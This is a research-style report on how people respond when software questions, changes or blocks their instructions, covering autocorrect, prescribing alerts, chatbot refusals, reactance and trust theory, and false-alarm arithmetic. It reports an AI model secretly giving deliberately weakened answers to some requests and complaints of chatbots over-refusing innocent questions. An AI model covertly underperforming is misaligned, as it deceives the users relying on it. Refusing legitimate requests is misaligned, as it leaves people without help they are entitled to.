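# How people respond when software overrules or questions their instructions

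## The ways software can depart from an instruction

Most software carries out its user's instructions most of the time, but some checks an instruction first and may change it, question it or decline to act on it. Phone keyboards do this with words, hospital prescribing systems with drug orders, some cars with speed, and chatbots with requests for help. Researchers have studied people's reactions for decades, but mostly within one field at a time, so those who study doctors and drug warnings tend to use different terms from those who study drivers or chatbots.

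Autocorrect is probably the best-known case. In The Star's *'I Am Not A Typo'* (2024), Cathal Wogan complains that phones generally try to change his first name to "Cathedral" or "Catholic". In *I'm not a typo, so why does autocorrect keep changing my name?*, Shah (2024) lists "Dirty", "Dorito" and "Duty" among the versions of her name, Dhruti, that she has had to answer to.

Ouyang, Rybach and colleagues (2017), in *Mobile Keyboard Input Decoding with Finite-State Transducers*, explain how Google's keyboard makes such changes. People get roughly 8–9% of letters wrong on a touchscreen, so the keyboard scores the letters tapped against similar words in its vocabulary. If the best alternative scores higher by a large enough margin, it replaces the typed word at the next space or punctuation mark. Requiring a smaller margin corrects more typos but also changes more words that were right, "sometimes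 without the user noticing". Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty for changing a valid word, which helps to keep "far" from becoming "fat". The penalty would not protect a surname missing from the vocabulary, but learning from the user's contacts and past typing can. *Detection is the central problem in real-word spelling correction* (2014) describes a test on Wikipedia articles in which a program changed "Beatty" to "Beauty" and "Riddle" to "Middle". Names usually recur within an article, and the program tended to make the same mistake each time.

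A chatbot can also refuse a request. In *I used to love Claude*, Grush (2026) complained that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had come to treat his questions as more "nefarious or controversial" than they were. Like Wogan's phone, it guessed wrongly about what a person meant. But the phone puts the wrong name into a message, possibly before Wogan looks, whereas someone whose chatbot refuses knows they have no answer.

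### From suggestion to refusal

In this report, software *overrules* a person when it blocks, changes or replaces their instruction, and a person *overrides* software when they go ahead despite its warning or block.

The mildest intervention is a suggestion, such as the strip of candidate words above a phone keyboard. A warning flags a possible problem but lets the user continue, like the red line that spell-checkers often put under the names Bukayo and Liyana but not under Nigel or Susan.

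A soft stop interrupts the user, who can dismiss it, sometimes only after giving a reason. A hard stop is a block that the user cannot override alone. *Clinical Decision Support System Used in Spinal Disorders*, a review of software that guides doctors' decisions, describes both for spinal scan orders. A soft stop lets the doctor continue after giving a reason, while a hard stop blocks an order that does not meet the guideline. Some hard stops can be lifted with outside help, such as the call to a pharmacist or specialist mentioned in *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*. An interlock prevents an action until a safety condition is met, then allows it without anyone's permission. A microwave oven, for example, will not run with its door open.

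Studies are harder to compare because they define hard and soft stops differently. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* defines a hard stop as any alert that a prescriber must respond to before moving on, and a soft stop as one the prescriber can close without making a decision. A box that demands a reason would therefore be a hard stop under this definition but a soft stop in the spinal review. The spinal review's stricter definition is more useful here because it marks the point at which the user no longer has the final say.

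In silent substitution, the software changes the instruction and carries on without asking or clearly saying so. Ordinary autocorrect does this, and Ouyang and colleagues extended it with "post-correction", in which the keyboard revises an earlier word once the user types the next one ("food luck" becomes "good luck"). In their test, this cut the error rate for tapped words from 5.78% to 5.07%. They still proposed limiting it to very recent words and high-confidence changes, because users might find it surprising and would lose time fixing its mistakes.

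AI companies have used silent substitution too. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it revealed in a paragraph of the 319-page system card (a document of safety disclosures) that the model would give deliberately weakened answers to some requests about cutting-edge AI development, without telling the user. The model did notify users when it blocked cybersecurity and biology requests. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that a backlash from researchers and developers began within hours, and that the company apologised and promised to make the restriction visible.

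Anthropic's explanation, reprinted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), describes a real trade-off. A visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, while a hidden one can have a narrower target and so interfere with fewer acceptable instructions. Anthropic had expected to affect only about 0.03% of traffic. The critics in Goldman's article were mostly AI researchers and policy experts, some of whom had their own work at stake, so the episode is weak evidence about whether ordinary users would prefer a rare hidden restriction or a more frequent visible one.

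For ChatGPT, OpenAI chose a middle course between announcing changes and making them silently. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that it might switch to another model when a conversation turned sensitive or emotional, and would name the active model when asked. A user who doesn't ask may miss the switch, much as someone who doesn't reread a text message may miss a changed word.

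A refusal declines all or part of a request. The blogger thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, quotes Anthropic's rules for its model on this point: Claude need not give its reasons for declining, but it should be open about the fact that it is not helping. An answer in general terms that leaves out the details judged risky is partial compliance. Pushback is an objection or question that comes before compliance or instead of it. (A system can push back and still be corrigible, which means that it does not resist correction or shutdown by the people entitled to order them.)

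| Form | Who has the last word | What the user can see | Cost of undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | The user | The alternative on offer | None |
| Warning | The user | The flag, though not always the reason | A glance or a click |
| Soft stop | The user | The interruption | A click or a reason, every time |
| Hard stop | The software, or a third party who can lift the block | The block | A phone call, a wait or another route |
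| Silent substitution | The software, unless the user notices | Only the altered result | A few seconds if the user catches it at once, possibly a great deal later |
| Refusal | The software, though the user can rephrase or go elsewhere | That it has declined, but not always why | Rewording, or finding another source |

The ranking by force is rough, and real products mix the forms. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes a system in which a less capable model usually answers a blocked request, and a notice and a label make the substitution visible. The user can switch back, but the original request may trigger the block again if it is still in the conversation. With automatic switching off, requests are still blocked, and the conversation pauses until the user edits the message or sends it to a weaker model. The checks also cover files and search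 results, so text the user never typed can trigger them. Anthropic charges for blocked requests in biology and two other categories, even when the block comes before any output.

### Why the software steps in

Software may stop people to protect them, to protect others, or because the instruction may not be what they meant. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, requires models to obey users except in categories that call for refusal or a safer form of answer. It puts instructions for self-harm and help with a violent act under one heading, harmful instructions, although blocking the first protects the person asking and blocking the second protects somebody else.

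Drug alerts interrupt a doctor to protect someone else, the patient, but the doctor normally wants the same result as the patient. A biologist whose request is blocked by Fable 5 doesn't benefit in this way. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic defends blocking such requests on the ground that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. The researcher goes without help in order to protect strangers from what some other user might do.

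The reason software departs from an instruction affects what can settle the dispute. If a keyboard has misread a name, the person who typed it knows what they meant, and one tap should be enough to correct it. A user's assurance that a question about malware is innocent cannot settle the matter in the same way, because an attacker would say the same thing. Anthropic therefore directs people who do legitimate defensive cybersecurity work to a verification programme. Grush's complaint involves more than one of these reasons, because a restriction meant to protect others depended on a guess about his intent. An innocent user can easily hear such a guess as an accusation. The stated reason may also affect how much reactance people feel, which is the desire to restore a freedom they think someone has threatened.

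### What researchers measure

Compliance means changing or dropping the instruction after the software intervenes. Both compliance and override can be hard to count accurately from computer records. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* concerns an alert that recommended blood pressure drugs for patients with kidney disease. Doctors who accepted the alert's preselected order went on to sign it only about a third of the time. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, many doctors who had apparently complied later entered the same order again, so the researchers counted any identical prescription for the same patient within 48 hours as an override.

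People can also switch a safeguard off, if the software allows it, or find a workaround, an informal way of getting the task done by going round the safeguard. Boonstra, Jonker and colleagues (2021), in *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, cite hospital staff who kept copies of patients' identity codes in several places to avoid scanning wristbands. At the Dutch hospital in their own study, doctors clicked "start patient visit" before the patient had arrived, because the system would not otherwise let them order blood tests. Boonstra and colleagues also class clicking away pop-ups as a workaround, but in the terms set out above it is an override, because the person goes through the safeguard rather than round it.

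Stated trust, satisfaction and blame are self-reports. Designers should want calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand, rather than as much trust as possible. Satisfaction can also mislead, since a user may resent a block that prevented an accident.

Most safeguards exist to prevent harm, but researchers measure harm much less often than clicks. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of overridden drug alerts. Only five looked at whether the drugs harmed patients, and all five found more harm after inappropriate overrides.

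Across the 23 studies, override rates ran from 46.2% to 96.2%. A high rate could result from careless doctors or useless alerts, and the rate alone is not enough to tell which. At one group of outpatient practices in the review, prescribers overrode 77.4% of drug-allergy alerts and 78.0% of alerts about prescribing for patients with poor kidney function. Clinicians who checked overrides against the patients' charts judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney ones. Most of the allergy alerts had therefore interrupted sound orders, while most of the kidney alerts gave advice that prescribers wrongly dismissed.

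Reviewers could accept "will monitor" as a good reason for overriding an alert, but the alert may still have been worth showing. Bad alerts can also make users careless. A nurse told Boonstra and colleagues about an allergy pop-up that appeared constantly: "At a certain point, you don't even read what the pop-up says." This decline in attention after many irrelevant warnings is called alert fatigue.

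### What each kind of evidence can establish

Theories of trust and resistance can predict who will resist and why, but not how large the effect will be on a hospital ward. Laboratory experiments can isolate a cause because the experimenter changes one feature and keeps the rest the same. However, participants usually have little at stake and may use the software for less than an hour.

Randomised field trials test cause and effect in real workplaces, but they have not covered every kind of intervention. According to *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, only alerts that interrupt the prescriber have support from randomised trials. Every study of passive alerts in the review reported good results, but none was randomised, so something else may have caused the improvement. Real settings also reveal harms that a laboratory would miss.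 The review mentions an alert close to a hard stop that caused clinically important delays in treatment.

Usage records can cover every click of thousands of people but show little about their reasons. Roadside counts have the same limitation, but drivers seldom know that anyone is counting, which is an advantage. Interviews and workplace observation show more about reasons, but the samples are small and these methods can also miss behavior. Two nurses and three doctors told Boonstra and colleagues about ignoring pop-ups, but the researchers never saw anyone do it in nearly seven hours of observation. They watched four doctors and two support staff but no nurses, and people may also behave better with a researcher beside them.

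Surveys cover more people, but their results depend heavily on which experiences a question groups together. MadTech Mag (2025) reported a campaign group's finding that 41% of UK adults have had autocorrect change their name or have seen software flag it as incorrect. That figure combines silent substitutions with warnings, and the campaign had an interest in a large number. Individual complaints like Grush's show that a problem exists, but not how common it is. Accident reports can trace step by step how a safeguard, or somebody's override of it, contributed to a death, but they cannot show how often this happens because nobody investigates the journeys on which the same safeguard worked.

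## Theories of why people comply, resist or stop listening

A doctor who dismisses an allergy alert may resent the interruption, may have learned that such alerts are usually wrong, or may have no time to read it. Psychologists who study reactance would look first at the resentment, while engineers who study trust in automation would look first at how often the alert has been right. An economic explanation would start with the time the alert takes. All three explanations can be true of the same doctor, but each has a different remedy: gentler wording, a more accurate alert, or fewer alerts.

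### Reactance

In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that when a freedom people believe they have is threatened or removed, they feel driven to get it back. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) recounts an early experiment in which people rated a record as much more desirable once they learned that they could not choose it as a gift. Later psychologists describe this reaction, called reactance, as a mixture of anger and negative thoughts, and *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions* cites a meta-analysis of 20 studies that supports this description.

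Losing a choice triggers reactance, so people may resist even a change that would benefit them. *Don't touch that dial* (Heatherly, Baker and Canfield, 2023) reviews several experiments on reactance to machines that try to persuade their users. A robotic washing machine provoked more reactance when it told people "You have to set the temperature to 40°C", and less when its goal matched theirs. Forceful advice provoked more reactance when it came from a robot, and more still when the robot moved its head and used facial expressions and tone of voice. If the same holds for chatbots, a refusal in a humanlike voice may annoy people more than a plain error message.

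Heatherly and colleagues asked 500 Americans to imagine that a smart thermostat had sent them a message about a new temperature setting. The wording ranged from "might" to "must". The new setting was either inside the person's preferred range or two degrees below it, and some messages included the current weather. "Must" raised average anger to 2.00 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.37 for "might", but the wording had no detectable effect on whether people said they would accept the change.

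Showing people the weather had a larger effect. When the setting was outside their range, people who saw the weather rated their likelihood of accepting it at 3.46 out of 5, compared with 2.82 for those who did not. The 3.46 rating is close to the ratings for settings inside the range. This is surprising because the message listed only the temperature, humidity and wind speed, without explaining why they called for a change. People may have worked out a reason for themselves. However, no one in the experiment would actually have been cold, and most participants reported little anger under any wording.

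Whether people resist a restriction also seems to depend on how final it is. In a study of 76 students, Laurin and colleagues told some that their government would definitely lower city speed limits, and others that it would do so if officials voted for it, which they probably would. Among frequent drivers, those who thought the change was certain liked lower limits more than a control group did, while those who thought it might still fail liked them less. A second study, with 258 Americans and a ban on using phones while driving, found the same pattern, even when the ban had only a "quite small" chance of failing. The pattern did not appear when the ban was to apply in India.

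This suggests that a hard stop might cause less resentment than a soft stop, because people accept what they can't change. But a block that a pharmacist can lift isn't final, and a chatbot's refusal doesn't seem final to a user who suspects that different wording would work. The participants were also reading about laws, not trying to finish a task.

Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm, in *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation*, argue that reactance to public policies is temporary. *Understanding and reducing opposition to system-level policies*, a summary of the same research, reports that people judged policies more harshly before they took effect than afterwards. The evidence comes from six experiments and survey data from nearly 50,000 people. The finding may not carry over to software, because a car ban takes effect once, while an alert can interrupt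 the same person every day.

Some restrictions provoke little reactance. In *Turning Restriction Into Change*, mandatory versions of an environmental scheme produced slightly more reactance than a voluntary one, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only about 110 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013) found in *Response to restrictive policies* that people reacted favourably to restrictions when nothing drew their attention to the restrictive side. A designer could take that as an argument for silent substitution, but the backlash over Claude Fable 5's hidden limits shows that users may react badly if they find out.

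### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley divided people's dealings with automation into four kinds. Use is voluntarily switching an automated system on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, and disuse is neglecting it or relying on it too little. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a task without due regard for how this will affect the people who work with the automation.

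Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) gives examples of people relying on automation too much (misuse) and too little (disuse). The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* applies the concern about misuse to AI, linking over-reliance to harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths.

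With a prescribing system, misuse would include assuming that an order is safe because no alert appeared, and disuse would include dismissing alerts unread. Abuse would include a hospital continuing to add alerts without considering how many a doctor can read. Parasuraman and Riley warn that abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse, so a manager's decision may be part of the reason a doctor dismisses alerts unread. They blame disuse largely on false alarms, which often arise because designers ignore how rare the dangerous condition is when they set the alarm's threshold.

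The four categories help assign responsibility, but they don't predict when a particular person will stop listening. Lee and See use trust to address that question.

### Calibrated trust

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine. Trust differs from reliance, which is a behaviour, and either can occur without the other. For example, a pilot may trust an autopilot but have no time to engage it. Similarly, a doctor's override does not prove that the doctor distrusts the alert.

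Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust leads to misuse, and distrust leads to disuse. Lee and See add two requirements. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes better systems from worse ones. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function at a particular time, or only to the system as a whole over the long run.

In the outpatient practices in Poly and colleagues' review, prescribers overrode kidney alerts, which were mostly sound, as often as allergy alerts, which were mostly needless. A lack of specific trust may help to explain this, since prescribers who judged each kind of alert separately would have paid more attention to the kidney alerts. The equal rates would make sense if the needless alerts had led prescribers to distrust the sound ones too, though they may also have had separate reasons for dismissing each kind.

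A person can base trust on a system's performance (what it does), its process (how it works) or its purpose (why someone built it). Trust with several of these bases tends to survive errors better than trust with only one. A user who knows only the track record may give up on the system after a run of mistakes, a reaction related to what researchers call algorithm aversion. A user who suspects that a block exists to protect the company from lawsuits may distrust the system even if it is accurate. In several studies that Lee and See review, trust changed substantially for some people and relatively little for others as the automation got better or worse.

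Even so, the theory implies that designers should make the system reliable and let users see that it is. This is harder than it sounds, because even a system that assesses nearly every instruction correctly can be wrong nearly every time it stops one.

### The false-alarm arithmetic

Suppose that software checks 1,000 instructions, of which 1 is harmful. It stops 95% of harmful instructions and 2% of harmless ones. On average, it will make 0.95 correct stops (95% of 1) and 19.98 wrong ones (2% of 999), so about 4.5% of its stops will be correct (0.95 ÷ 20.93).

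In general, if *b* is the share of instructions that are harmful, *h* the share of those that the software catches, and *f* the share of harmless instructions that it wrongly stops, then the share of stops that are right is

*p* = *bh* ÷ (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The maker of this system could truthfully advertise that it handles 98% of instructions correctly, even though its users would find that more than 95% of its interruptions were mistaken. The 98% includes all the harmless instructions that went through without comment, which users have no reason to notice.

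| Change to the system or its task | Correct stops per 1,000 | Wrong stops per 1,000 | Share of stops that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 19.98 | 4.5% |
| It catches every harmful instruction | 1.00 | 19.98 | 4.8% |
| It wrongly stops 0.1% instead of 2% | 0.95 | 1.00 | 49% |
| 10 instructions in 1,000 are harmful instead of 1 | 9.50 | 19.80 | 32% |

Catching every harmful instruction would barely raise the share of stops that are right. For half of the stops to be right, wrong stops must fall to 0.95 per 1,000, a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, or roughly a twentieth of the original. The designer could achieve this by requiring stronger evidence before the software steps in, but the software would then miss more real dangers. Under a standard textbook model, in which the danger scores for harmful and harmless instructions follow bell curves of equal width, the same detector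 would catch only about 69% of harmful instructions when half its stops were right. Checking only the riskier instructions also raises the share of right stops, as the last row shows, if someone can identify those instructions in advance.

The numbers are invented, but the problem is common. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) noted that only a small proportion of a detector's warnings may be true, even when the detector is very sensitive and its threshold very strict. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* makes the same point about cars, where collisions are so rare that most alarms from a good system will be false.

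### When a stop is worth heeding

A stop that is right 4.5% of the time may still be worth heeding if the harm is bad enough. Let *H* be the harm that the user avoids by heeding a correct stop, and *C* the cost of giving way to a wrong one. Someone who wants the best result on average should heed the stop when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

At *p* = 4.5%, there are about 21 wrong stops for every correct one, so heeding a stop makes sense only if the harm it could prevent is more than about 21 times *C*, the loss from giving way to a wrong stop. If that loss is ten minutes, the harm must be worse than losing about three and a half hours. A potentially fatal drug interaction easily passes this test if an equally good drug is available, but it may not if the patient urgently needs this drug, because *C* is then large too.

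*So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) used similar reasoning to defend computer users who ignore security advice. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that people will reject advice, and should, unless the effort of following it is less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. About 0.37% of users fell for phishing (fake sites that steal passwords) each year. If each victim spent ten hours clearing up, the average loss was 2.22 minutes per user per year. Advice that abolished phishing would therefore be worth at most 0.36 seconds of effort a day. Checking web addresses for a minute a day would take up 164 times as much of users' time as phishing did.

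Herley observed that security experts tend to describe the worst case, while users respond to what usually happens. If one user in 270 becomes a victim each year, the worst-case harm is 270 times the average harm per user. Experts also tend to treat users' time as free, but Herley valued one hour from every American adult online at $2.6 billion.

One of Herley's examples is the browser warning about a faulty certificate, the file that vouches for a website's identity. He found no evidence that this warning had ever saved anyone from harm. Phishing sites rarely triggered it because most used no certificate, and he suggested that attackers were deliberately avoiding the warning. If so, the warnings did some good even though almost every one that users saw was false. Users can judge whether to heed a safeguard by how often its stops are correct, but designers can't decide whether to remove it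 on that basis alone, because the share of correct stops leaves out the people whom the safeguard deters.

The rule also assumes that users know *p*, which they have to estimate from experience. With the figures above, about 40% of users would see no correct stop among their first 20. Users may also not recognize a correct stop, since the harm never happens. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) lists such misjudgments of automation's value among the causes of both misuse and disuse. So the rule describes what a well-informed user should do, and real users may depart from it in either direction.

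### When the harm falls on someone else

So far the person who heeds the stop has also been the one who avoids the harm. When somebody else would suffer, the user's decision depends on how much they care about that person. If *w* is the weight they give to the harm, they will heed the stop when

*p* × *w* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Someone who gives a stranger's loss a tenth of the weight of their own will heed the stop that is right 4.5% of the time only if the harm is about 210 times the burden of stopping. If they give the stranger's loss no weight, no level of accuracy is enough. In Herley's account, bank customers who ignored security warnings came close to this case, because they were mostly risking the bank's money. Banks refunded nearly all stolen money, and US rules capped a customer's liability at $50 if they reported the loss within two days, even if they had been negligent.

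The original rule still holds for society as a whole, because the harm is just as large whoever suffers it. A user can therefore have good selfish reasons to override a stop that ought to stand, which is the main economic argument for hard stops. The company that writes the safeguard, by contrast, has a reason to stop users too often, because it may be blamed for harm but does not lose the ten minutes.

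Doctors usually give a patient's safety a high weight, and an alert may tell them something they have forgotten. But a biologist whose harmless question is blocked by a chatbot learns nothing from the block. She knows her own intentions, so for her the chance that it has caught a malicious user is practically zero, however accurate it is across all users. For someone who wants to cause the harm, *w* is negative, and they will try hardest to get round a stop when it is correct.

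### Where the accounts disagree

The theories disagree most clearly about how people respond when the software was right to block them. Reactance theory predicts anger even then, because the person has still lost a choice. The simplest version of calibrated trust predicts that people will stop resenting the software once they learn it is usually right. Lee and See's full account suggests that accuracy may not be enough, because trust also depends on process (how the software works) and purpose (why it was built).

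Heatherly and colleagues' thermostat offers a partial test, because a setting inside the user's own range is close to a correct intervention. Among people who got such a setting and also saw the weather, messages that said "must" still produced more anger than messages that said "might" (1.66 against 1.16), which favours reactance as an explanation of feelings. But acceptance depended on the temperature and the weather information, not on how bossy the message was, which fits the other two accounts better. Measuring only anger or only overrides would have missed one of these results.

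The observations below would help to separate the three explanations.

| What researchers could observe | Reactance | Calibrated trust | Costs and benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users learn that a block was right | They stay angry | Trust rises and resentment fades | They heed more stops if they had underestimated *p* |
| False alarms fall, with the same wording and force | Anger at each stop hardly changes | Heeding rises as users notice | Heeding rises once the expected harm outweighs the cost |
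| Wording becomes more commanding, with the same accuracy | More anger and more overrides | Little change | No change |
| Overriding takes more effort | A stronger urge to override | Little change | Fewer overrides |
| The harm moves from the user to a stranger | No clear prediction | Little change if users still trust the system's purpose | More overrides |
| Users then meet an unrelated restriction | More resistance to that too | No change | No change |

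There is already some evidence on the last of these. Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues (2021), in *Vaccination policy reactance*, found in Germany and the United States that reactance to compulsory COVID-19 vaccination could lower people's intention to get a flu jab or follow other protective measures. Distrust of the same health authorities might also explain that result, so it does not clearly favour the reactance account. *The reactive spiral* (2024) found that one threat to people's freedom increased their reactance to a second even when the two were unrelated, which is harder to explain by distrust. If software has this effect, a pointless pop-up in one program could make people less patient with a sensible warning in another, and the second program's makers could not fix the problem by improving its accuracy.

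## Laboratory experiments on autocorrect, alarms and algorithmic advice

Autocorrect is convenient for testing these theories because it overrules people often and experimenters can tell when it is wrong. Participants usually copy a phrase from the screen, so the experimenter knows what they meant to type. If the phrase contains "Doyle" and autocorrect changes it, the change is a mistake.

### How a keyboard decides to replace a word

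A touchscreen registers where a finger landed, which is only a clue to the letter the person wanted. The keyboard combines that clue with a language model, which estimates how likely each word is:

score of a word = probability of these taps if the user meant that word × probability of the word

*STAR* (2025), which describes a typing system for augmented reality, gives an example in which "thw" scored 0.425, "the" 0.312 and "thr" 0.266 based on the taps alone. The score for "thw" is about 1.36 times the score for "the", so "the" ranks higher overall if the language model rates it more than 1.36 times as likely as "thw". "The" easily passes that threshold because it is the most common word in English.

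The same multiplication can produce the wrong word even when someone types correctly. Suppose a person types a rare surname, and the taps fit it 50 times better than they fit some common word. If the language model rates the common word 1,000 times more likely, the common word wins by 20 to 1. *Can Capacitive Touch Images Enhance Mobile Keyboard Decoding?* (2024) acknowledges that a strong language signal can change a letter even when the user hit the right key. Its method rules out implausible keys before the language model is applied, which in one example cut the candidates from 28 to 7. In effect, a tap near the centre of a key counts as a clear instruction. Ouyang and colleagues' penalty for changing a valid word has a similar purpose but applies to whole words.

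### What a wrong correction costs

Alharbi, Stuerzlinger and Putze (2020), in *The Effects of Predictive Features of Mobile Keyboards*, recruited 170 people online and analysed data from 150 of them. Each used their own phone to copy 30 short phrases from Enron emails. They turned off their usual autocorrect and used the researchers' version. It was cruder than the method above and replaced an unrecognised word with a dictionary word that differed by one or two letters.

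The software made 1,238 corrections, of which 93% were right. It most often corrected "you" and "the". The wrong corrections often involved names, including Dowd, Diane, Omaha and Doyle. A wrong correction took 5.5 seconds to fix on average, about twice the 2.72 seconds that participants spent fixing their own mistakes in each phrase that had any. Participants left 36% of the wrong corrections unfixed, because they did not notice or did not care. They noticed another 30% at once and backspaced to undo them.

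By this measure, autocorrect is still worth having. If each right correction saves the typist 2.72 seconds and each wrong one wastes 5.5, autocorrect saves time overall if more than about 67% of corrections are right (5.5 ÷ 8.22). Yet Alharbi and colleagues found no significant difference in speed between phrases with autocorrections and phrases without. This comparison is biased against autocorrect, because a phrase only had a correction if someone had typed a word that the dictionary did not recognise, and those phrases would probably have been slower anyway.

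Word suggestions did worse. Picking words from the strip above the keyboard saved 3.43 characters per phrase, but entering a word this way took about two seconds longer than entering the average word. Length may explain some of that gap, since picked words averaged seven letters and the words in the phrases averaged only about four.

Quinn and Zhai's *A Cost–Benefit Study of Text Entry Suggestion Interaction* (2016) provides better evidence, since it varied the suggestions directly. It compared a keyboard that always showed suggestions, one that never did, and one that showed them only when their estimated probability passed a threshold. The more often the keyboard showed suggestions, the fewer keys people pressed and the more they liked it, but the slower they typed. Reading a suggestion takes time even if the user then ignores it. *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing* (2026)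 points out that people already divide their attention between the keys and the text, and the suggestion strip adds a third place to look.

Roy, Berlioux and colleagues (2021), in *Typing Efficiency and Suggestion Accuracy*, found a similar gap between how satisfied people were with suggestions and how fast they typed. They set the accuracy of the suggestions by controlling how soon the right one appeared for 36 people typing on a desktop computer, a tablet and a phone. Accuracy greatly affected satisfaction, but typing became faster only at the highest level of accuracy, and only on the tablet and phone. A company that judged its keyboard by user ratings could therefore raise those ratings with changes that made the keyboard more intrusive and slower to use.

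### Frustration with failed corrections

In *Auto-Cucumber* (2022), Alharbi and Stuerzlinger measured annoyance directly. They assigned each of 20 students to one of four conditions: no autocorrect, perfect autocorrect, or autocorrect that failed 10% or 20% of the time. Perfect autocorrect was possible only because the software had access to the phrase the student was copying. When the software was set to fail, it substituted a similar-looking wrong word. The students typed 30 phrases and rated their frustration, effort, and mental and physical demand from 1 to 7 at the start and after every five phrases.

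Students were least frustrated with perfect autocorrect and most frustrated when autocorrect failed 20% of the time or was absent. Those without autocorrect also reported the most mental demand and complained more openly than those whose autocorrect kept failing. At least one participant blamed themselves instead of the software: "I am very bad typer".

These results are less certain than the published statistics suggest. Each condition had only five students, so one irritable person could shift a group's average. The analysis also appears to treat the 140 ratings as independent, although they came from 20 people, and someone who is annoyed after ten phrases will probably still be annoyed after fifteen. The large gap between perfect autocorrect and none is believable, but the experiment is too small to establish how much worse a 20% failure rate is than a 10% one.

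In the interviews afterwards, students described harm that the typing task's measure, five and a half seconds of editing, could not capture. One student had sent a family group a message in which "dear" had become "dead". Another had sent a group chat a slang word in place of someone's surname, and a third had accidentally sent a curse word to his boss. A student also credited a friend's marriage to autocorrect changing "have" to "love".

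### Why rare failures loom large

In an online study by Alharbi and colleagues, autocorrections made up 0.6% of everything the software logged. They compare this with 0.7% in an earlier study that recorded people's everyday typing. Most corrections are right, so wrong ones are a tiny fraction of typing events, yet people often complain about them.

Part of the explanation is that every letter counts as an event, so even a frequent correction looks rare. The 7% of corrections that were wrong come to about 87, or one for every 52 phrases (roughly 320 words). At that rate, someone who types 1,000 words a day would see about three wrong corrections daily. A current keyboard should do better than the researchers' simple version, but some people will still see more mistakes than the average, since a person called Doyle, for example, may get the same wrong correction every time they sign a message.

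People also seem to weigh a failure more heavily than an equal success. Quinn and Cockburn tested this with a feature that helps people select text by snapping to whole words. When snapping was unhelpful, participants in one experiment had to turn it off by moving backwards, which undid part of their selection. In a second experiment, they pressed a key and waited, which took about as long but lost no progress. As Quinn and Cockburn's model predicted, participants were averse to the feature in the first experiment but not the second. A wrong autocorrection is more like the first experiment, because it removes a word the person had typed correctly.

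*Probability Weighting in Interactive Decisions* (Cockburn, Gutwin and colleagues, 2022) offers a second explanation, which is that people tend to overreact to improbable events and underreact to probable ones. If so, they will treat a rare failure as more likely than it is and use accurate assistance too little. They will also use inaccurate assistance too much, because they overreact to its rare successes. A reanalysis of data from an earlier experiment showed both tendencies. This matters for the rule about when a stop is worth heeding, because it suggests that users misjudge *p*, the share of stops that are right, in a predictable direction.

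In *The Limits of Expert Text Entry Speed on Mobile Keyboards with Autocorrect*, Banovic, Sethapakdi and colleagues (2019) modelled expert typists and concluded that experts' dislike of making errors limits their speed even when autocorrect is very accurate. Experts type carefully to avoid mistakes that the software would have fixed.

Few people switch autocorrect off. *Effects of Personality Type on Trust in Autocorrect and Preferences* (Kneifel, Spaeth and Stuerzlinger, 2022) found that 18 of its 22 participants had it on, although seven of those 18 said they did not trust it. This matches Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance, but leaving autocorrect on may not be a considered choice. Some participants did not know it was optional or could not find the setting, and most of the students in *Auto-Cucumber* needed help to turn it off.

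### When nobody notices: genes that became dates

Microsoft Excel converts entries that look like dates into dates, and for years the symbols of several human genes looked like dates. When a biologist entered SEPT2, the symbol for septin 2, Excel changed it to "2-Sep". It changed MARCH1 to "1-Mar". Excel did this without asking for confirmation, and could do it as soon as someone opened a plain data file that another program had produced. These changes are easier to miss than changes to a text message, because few people reread a spreadsheet with 20,000 rows.

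Bioinformaticians described the problem in 2004. In *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016) used software to scan the supplementary spreadsheets of papers that 18 journals published between 2005 and 2015. Of 3,597 papers with gene lists in Excel files, 704, or about one in five, contained converted names that authors, reviewers and editors had all had a chance to spot.

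Gene name errors kept accumulating after the 2016 paper publicized them, even though anyone who knew about the problem could prevent it by formatting the column as text. Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021), in *Gene name errors: Lessons not learned*, scanned papers from 2014 to 2020 and found errors in 3,436 of 11,117 articles with Excel gene lists, or 30.9%. This rate was higher than in the 2016 paper partly because the newer software also detected gene names that had become five-digit numbers. Excel stores a date as a count of days, so a SEPT2 entered in 2016 can end up as 42615. Both studies counted files with errors and did not measure how many scientific conclusions were wrong as a result.

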